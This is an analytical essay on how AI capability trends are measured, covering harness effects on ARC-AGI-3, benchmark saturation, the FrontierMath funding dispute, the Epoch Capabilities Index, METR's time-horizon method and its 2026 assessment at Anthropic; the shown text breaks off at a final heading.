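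Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and drops the oldest part of the game's history once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from a few months earlier, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output, when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it.

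ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair. According to The Decoder, the two sides disagreed over whether the official test had used an outdated interface. ARC Prize later began to report results from both the standard harness and the adapted one. I think both are defensible, since the standard harness tests models under equal conditions and the adapted one is closer to what customers use.

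 A trend can use either, provided it uses the same one throughout.

The table combines figures from Faisal, OpenAI and two ARC Prize publications, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
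| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Which model is best depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. Mixing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points in eight weeks, but only 55 points if both models use the standard harness. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model launched, but OpenAI relied on the higher one when it declared the start of the AGI era, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

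Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The low setting cost more, at about $38,000 for the whole test compared with about $26,000 for the maximum, so neither the price nor the name of the setting is enough to describe a run.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to change a harness, but the change makes their earlier and later scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch made a major upgrade to its harness for that benchmark in February 2026. Scores from before and after the upgrade differ by an unknown amount because of the harness, not the models.

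### Saturation

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to the ceiling in under six months. The benchmark came out in late March 2026, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the adapted harness at the start of September.

Researchers learn little from a test when scores are near either end of its range. With the adapted harness, all six of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the maximum setting did not score highest. The same settings differed by up to 45 points on the standard harness, where scores can still rise. This leaves very few useful results for measuring a trend. OpenAI's models jumped from the bottom of the range to the top within two releases, and two results are not enough to show whether the pace changed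 between them.

A test can remain useful after scores approach the maximum if it also records a measure that can keep improving. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and a later model could use even fewer, although the percentage score can hardly rise. However, the usual response to near-maximum scores is to write a harder test. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Its scores will start a new series, which researchers can connect to the old one only by giving the same models both tests.

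### Scores from developers and from independent testers

Most launch announcements contain scores that the developer measured itself. An independent run often gives a different number even when neither side has made a mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why its results differed from OpenAI's for models such as o3. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer, or the results may have differed because one version of the question set had 180 problems and the other had 290.

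OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on the same games, and its preferred settings raised the score by 25 points. ARC Prize independently tested GPT-6 Astra with the adapted harness, and the score matched the 99.9% that OpenAI had announced. In both cases the harness explains the disagreement, so there is no need to suspect that anyone misreported a result. Comparing two companies' self-reported scores can still be misleading, because each company chooses the settings that suit its own models.

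Testing every model with the same harness removes this problem. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a run in which the benchmark's own team tested the current models with one small agent program. Such runs are better for measuring trends than developers' scores, though the SWE-bench team doesn't update its official leaderboard often.

Developers also choose which results to show. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 as somewhat selected to flatter the company's models, and some of the charts include no competitor. Selective reporting can make a model appear to lead when it is no better than its competitor. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good one on ten tests of 100 questions each, and both score around 70%. If the errors are independent, the company's model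 will lead by about 10 points on the test that favors it most. Reporting only that test would be misleading, even though the score is accurate.

The selection of benchmarks in launch announcements also changes over time. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath featured prominently in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September, but neither is among the charts Mowshowitz lists for GPT-6.2 in November. Dropping them was reasonable because both were nearly saturated by then, but anyone who relies on launch announcements can no longer track scores on them.

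Training towards a test is harder to detect than contamination, because a developer can do it without seeing the questions, for example by generating thousands of similar puzzles and training on those. In the 2026 ARC Prize contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Beam 1.0, a general-purpose model from the company Reflection, scored 23.5% on ARC Prize's own list. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the small model's higher score does not make it the more capable one. Researchers can look for this kind of training by giving models a new test of the same skill and checking whether the models that led on the old test still lead.

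### Private test sets and the FrontierMath case

Keeping benchmark questions secret prevents most contamination, but an organization has to hold them. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on hidden tasks. When it tests a commercial model, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so it calls the set used for these tests semi-private. It also has a separate, fully private set that is theoretically free from leaks.

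FrontierMath shows why it matters who controls a benchmark's questions. Epoch AI approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

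Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of o3. It then disclosed the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, although the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

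The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* turned the matter into a public dispute in January 2025. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI denied having trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI's project lead believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but could not vouch for the score until there was a holdout set to test o3 on. Meyer (2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus as arguing that companies deserve to be taken seriously only if they disclose what they had access to and how they used it.

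Even if the owner of the problems promised in writing not to train on them, it would still have an advantage. It could test each intermediate version of a model on the problems and keep the best, or see which areas of mathematics the model does poorly in and buy training data for those. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but its competitors could not have done so.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also planned a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It later gave the hardest problems, Tier 4, stronger protection. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 problems in the three easier tiers but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps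 the other 20 to itself.

If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should score lower on the held-out problems than on the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro did in the easier tiers (42% against 52%), but in Tier 4 it scored much higher on the held-out problems (55% against 25%). Neither difference is statistically significant. The groups are so small that even the 30-point gap in Tier 4 would arise by chance about 7% of the time under an exact test. The result for the easier tiers is compatible with no advantage from access, but also with an advantage of about 25 points. Testing other companies' models on the same two groups would show whether the held-out problems are harder.

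OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, missing about one of its 43 problems. If that score includes the held-out problems, access to solutions cannot explain it, because the model must have solved nearly all of those too.

### The main kinds of public measure

Besides fixed question sets and agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, public measures include ratings from voting sites. People on these sites compare two anonymous answers to a question and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The ratings have no maximum, but they may partly reflect a preference for an answer's style or length.

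Questions that are newly written or about future events cannot be in a model's training data. The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* are ones that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there were no solutions to leak when the collection was released. Price and speed are easy to measure, but companies set prices for commercial reasons. The ratings below are rough judgements of usefulness for measuring capability trends.

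| Kind of measure | Reliability | Validity | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | High with about 1,000 sound questions, low with 50 | Moderate, and lower once developers train towards the test | About 18 months for SWE-bench Verified; longer if the questions stay secret and hard |
| Agent tasks | Moderate, because scores depend on harness and budget | Fairly high if the tasks resemble real work, lower for games | Under six months for ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness |
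| Human preference votes | High with many votes, but voters and their questions change | Low to moderate, because style affects votes | Long, because ratings have no maximum |
| Forecasting or newly written questions | Moderate, because batches differ in difficulty | High for the skill they test | Long, as long as someone keeps writing them |
| Price and speed | High | Low on their own, moderate at a fixed level of performance | Long |

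## Turning benchmark results into a trend

Benchmarks become too easy so quickly that no single one covers the whole period from GPT-4 to today's models. To follow progress over several years, researchers must put results from different tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by combining scores from many benchmarks. METR's time horizon uses one large set of tasks and measures their difficulty by how long they take people to complete.

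### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The ECI borrows its method from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Its formula, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is

score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *C* is the ability of an AI model, *D* is the difficulty of a benchmark, and the slope *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones.

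No model needs to have taken every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common. Suppose there are three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and two tests, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 0.1. The easy test has a difficulty of 145. Ash took only the easy test and scored 27%, so its ability is 135. Birch took both tests. It scored 62% on the easy one, so its ability is 150, and 38% on the hard one, so the hard test's difficulty is 155. Cedar took only the hard test and scored 73%, so its ability is 165.

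Cedar's estimated ability is 30 points higher than Ash's, although the two never answered the same question. This gap depends entirely on Birch. If Birch had been lucky and scored 45% on the hard test, the estimates would be 152 for that test's difficulty and 162 for Cedar's ability. The real index has many links like Birch, so it is less sensitive to any one of them, but it also has to estimate the slopes.

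The formula shows why the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. On the easy test, raising ability from 150 to 160 lifts the score from 62% to 82%, but raising it from 180 to 190 lifts the score only from 97% to 99%. On 100 questions, a two-point difference could easily be luck. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its estimated ability is about

1 / (a × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

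The table applies this to two tests of 100 questions, one with a difficulty of 145 and one with a difficulty of 185.

| True ability | Score at difficulty 145 | Standard error of ability | Score at difficulty 185 | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62% | 2.1 | 3% | 5.9 |
| 160 | 82% | 2.6 | 8% | 3.8 |
| 180 | 97% | 5.9 | 38% | 2.1 |
| 190 | 99% | 9.6 | 62% | 2.1 |

The old test barely separates a model at 180 from one at 190, and the new test is almost as imprecise for a model at 150. Measuring a long trend requires both tests, and enough models scored on both to link them.

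The formula does not fix the scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling all the distances while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point on the index is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a ten-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by *e*, or about 2.7.

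To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index on 500 resampled versions of the data (the bootstrap method) and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of each model's scores. In the data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and Meta's much older LLaMA-7B scores 96.0 (range 85.6 to 103.4). GPT-5 has no range because its score is 150 by definition, so any error in its results affects the other models' scores instead.

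Existing scores also change, because each new result can shift the estimates for old models and tests. In Epoch AI's earlier data, which end in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. Neither lead exceeds the uncertainty, but it is still unwise to combine scores downloaded on different dates in one trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

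The ECI can combine very different tests because its scale has no meaning outside the index. METR gives up some of this breadth to measure tasks in time, a unit that everyone understands. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task length is four hours.

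*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines the 228 tasks in METR's suite up to mid-2026. About four people typically tried each task. However, METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

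ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero:

t = 2^(α/β)

If α is 6 and β is 1, the time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The model would succeed in 27% of attempts at tasks twice as long. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be about 24 minutes.

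A time horizon measures task difficulty, though many readers take it to be the length of time a model can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

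### From a seven-month doubling to the end of the scale

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They put the horizon of the best models of the day, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It may have doubled every four months since 2024, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also notes. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

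At first, the evidence for this faster pace came from only a few models. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons with a larger and partly different suite of tasks, and the doubling time for models since 2024 was again about four months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR acknowledges that the new suite slightly changes what is being estimated, because a time horizon always refers to a particular set of tasks. METR also warns that the new suite still has relatively few tasks hard enough for the newest models.

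*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a prediction Cotra made in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally because there are few very long tasks, and the times humans need to complete them are more often guesses.

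METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. The model could therefore have been well behind the trend or far ahead of it.

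The interval is wide because the 50% point is hard to locate when a model rarely fails. Suppose a model solves three of a suite's five tasks longer than 16 hours. Its true success rate on tasks that long could be anything from 15% to 95%, and the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere. More attempts at the same five tasks would help little, because repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in only about 60%. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours with its task suite as unreliable.

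The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Timing a professional on a two-week task costs at least ten times as much as on an eight-hour one, and METR needs several people to try each task.

In METR's latest position, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

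### Tests for a change of pace

An exponential rise in time horizons and a straight line on the ECI can describe the same progress, because the ECI works like a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI therefore used the logarithm of the time horizon when it tested for acceleration in April 2026. It also tested the ECI and two indices it built for the purpose, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

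The mathematics index applies the same kind of formula as the ECI to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. If every model above a certain ability solves a question and every model below it fails, the best-fitting slope is infinite. Epoch AI therefore added a small penalty for extreme slopes and set it so that 95% of slopes were within a factor of ten of the median.

WeirdML V2 needed another adjustment, because guessing can earn a model some points and nobody can reach 100% on some of the tasks. Epoch AI rescaled each result as

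adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (highest possible accuracy − guessing rate)

and set negative values to zero. If guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 95%, for example, an accuracy of 60% becomes 50%.

Epoch AI then compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain point, checked its predictions for the following months, then added another release and repeated the test. Because the test measured only predictions, a flexible curve gained no advantage from fitting the noise in old data. The main criterion was the average error over the next six months.

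Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. This held when Epoch AI counted only mainline releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it used daily values so that more frequent releases could not look like faster progress. Several curves that speed up gradually also predicted well, so the data show that progress accelerated but not whether the acceleration happened in one step or is still going on.

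Epoch AI has published three sets of estimates:

| Epoch AI's data | Measure | Time of the break | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2025 | ECI | April 2024 | 90% faster |
| To December 2025 | Time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster |
| To April 2026 | ECI, time horizon and mathematics index | Arrival of reasoning models | A jump, then 2 to 3 times as fast |
| To April 2026 | WeirdML V2 index | None found | None found |
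| To August 2026 | ECI | September 2024 | From 6 to 14 points a year |

The break in April 2024 is odd, since OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September. The most recent analysis suggests an explanation: a fit that forces two lines to meet will tend to put the bend before a jump, even if nothing changed until the jump itself. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at 132.6. Reasoning models therefore brought a jump of almost 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace, as well as a steeper slope. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in February 2024.

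On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted the results best. The reason may be that the test tightly limits attempts and tools. If so, much of the acceleration on other measures comes from models learning to use many attempts and tools well, which is a real gain in ability but a narrower one than the ECI's name suggests.

A break in the trend could also have gone undetected because the record from before the reasoning models is short. Suppose that five leading models, spread evenly over a year, scatter around their trend by 1.5 points. The standard error of the slope is then 1.9 points a year and, with so few models, the 95% interval extends 6 points a year either way. An estimate of 6 points a year would be compatible with anything from no progress to 12 points a year. WeirdML V2 is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, but it is a good reason to look for other tests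 with the same kind of limits.

### The current frontier

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored about the same as the new record. Epoch AI's earlier trend, fitted to models up to June, predicted 168 points for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The new record is about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it, and roughly at the upper end of the interval.

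This could be the start of another acceleration, but one or two releases aren't enough to tell. In mid-August, the best public model was still Claude Fable 5 from June, and its score of 162.5 was 2 points below the trend. Anyone who judged the pace by the latest release would have seen a slowdown in August and a surge in November.

### The choice of benchmarks

An index of many tests is less sensitive to a flaw in any one of them, but it cannot correct for a bias they share. If an index adds programming tests while labs train hardest on programming, it will rise faster than general ability. This is hard to notice because the formula gives each model a single ability score across all tests.

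A single score can obscure differences between models, as a comparison with METR's data shows. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, but Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours, roughly twice that of GPT-5. The error ranges on the horizons are wide, but one would expect such a difference if the two models were equally good on average and Opus 4.5 were better at long software tasks.

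The three measures that sped up overlap in subject matter, and how much this weakens the case for a general acceleration depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If any two of *n* equally precise measures have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Three measures with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15. The actual correlation is unknown, but it must be considerable, since the three also test the same models. Epoch AI says itself that the acceleration may be less general than its results suggest, and would like to include benchmarks from other fields that cover a long enough period.

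### What equal steps mean

Saying that progress is "twice as fast" makes sense only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A degree Celsius is the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a small step in a benchmark score can be a huge gain in capability or almost none. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would transform the world, and a higher success rate would matter much less. Lewis thinks benchmarks may support only a ranking, in which case they couldn't show whether progress is accelerating.

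The objection is correct that equal steps on the ECI may not be equal gains in usefulness. Equal steps only multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by equal factors. Stretching the upper part of the scale would leave every model's rank unchanged but turn a steady trend into an accelerating one.

Some conclusions do not depend on how the scale is spaced. Stretching a scale smoothly can gradually bend a straight line but cannot create a sudden jump in it. Some of the evidence for a change in 2024 and 2025 depends only on how models rank. GPT-4.5, the last and best of the leading non-reasoning models, scored 4 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model released three days earlier. It is therefore well established that a better method arrived, but the exact ratio of the old pace to the new one depends partly on the scale.

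The time horizon does not avoid the problem even though hours are a fixed unit, because a trend depends on how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the results of 26 AI models. They gave each task its own difficulty and allowed the link between human time and difficulty to curve, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

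The curved relationship predicted held-out results better than the straight one. It considerably changed the horizons of six models in the 2 to 15 minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals, but barely changed those of the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

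Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so its method cannot have built the trend into them. But they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way for tasks of several days or weeks. If it levels off again in that range, future horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability.

### Sensitivity to modelling choices

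METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops this assumption and carries the uncertainty through to the final results, which widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times of those who succeed suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

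The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is not very surprising, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error of this kind, which is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people. Checking this would require more of METR's data. Suppose a model's horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks. Measured against that group, the horizon would have doubled four times, or once every three months.

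METR has also defended its choice of an exponential curve, which fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola. METR sees no sign yet of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. Epoch AI's later finding that growth sped up does not contradict METR's result, since most of the reasoning models came out after METR compared the curves.

### From gradable tasks to ordinary work

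METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) states that models at the time could not reliably do even fairly simple computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

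METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do all jobs. First, its tasks suit a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, while an experienced employee would do much more in eight hours. Second, the tasks cover only a few fields. Third, they are "cleaner" than most jobs, with clear instructions, no colleagues and a result that a computer can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

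A high rank on the ECI does not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to quantify the gap by comparing time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace.

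Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models, so Naam's comparison uses an estimate converted from another index, and any error in the conversion counts as a failure of the chart. The rest is consistent with METR's expectations, since METR thinks horizons for all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude. In its study of other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, horizons differed in length but their growth was similarly exponential.

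Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations. A difference in growth rate would be harder for METR to accommodate than a constant lag. If ordinary work lags by a constant factor, the public trend still gives the right pace and only the date is wrong. If the factor keeps growing, the public trend is too steep for the work that matters most. Four months of data from one company are too few to show which is happening, and a company's mix of tasks can change as employees give harder work to better models.

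The time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of its difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own finding that this time is only weakly related to AI success in video understanding, and to a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. In such fields, a model can fail at a ten-minute task and succeed at a ten-hour one, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time means little.

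METR's November update includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of inflated claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks but thinks much more work is needed. Two ratings a year apart are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.

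## What outside researchers learn when a lab lets them in

Public benchmarks cannot show how good a lab's unreleased models are, or why its models are improving. METR studied both questions at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, in what it calls a high-access assessment, where outsiders see a lab's non-public data and question its staff. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI was the main reason.

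### The terms of the assessment

Anthropic invited METR to do the study (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

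The data included most of what outsiders usually lack. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores of internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staff numbers and figures on AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR relied on Anthropic's test results for those models, so any mistake in how Anthropic ran the tests would carry over into METR's estimate.

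METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended on them. This mattered because readers might otherwise have assumed that the published evidence was all METR had relied on.

The arrangement still left METR dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

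### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, the newest models are also further apart in ability, and progress has sped up more. When METR varied such choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore support some acceleration but don't establish how much. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores even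 less informative.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are less reliable. Testing old and new models from several companies on unfamiliar tasks could help decide between these explanations, since a model tuned to benchmarks should lose more of its lead on such tasks.

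Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If temporary problems had held the company back from a normal pace of 13 points a year, the later pace is only about 1.5 times normal. The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which also fell quickly after a long plateau.

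METR based its overall judgement on more than the index, including evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The past year may therefore have brought as much progress as 16 months to three years at the old pace.

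Even the low end of that range would be a considerable change. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI acceleration, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) of a Haiku model, so METR's 1.9 was not a large revision. METR added an independent analysis of the trend and the scores of models that the public had never seen.

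### What unreleased models added

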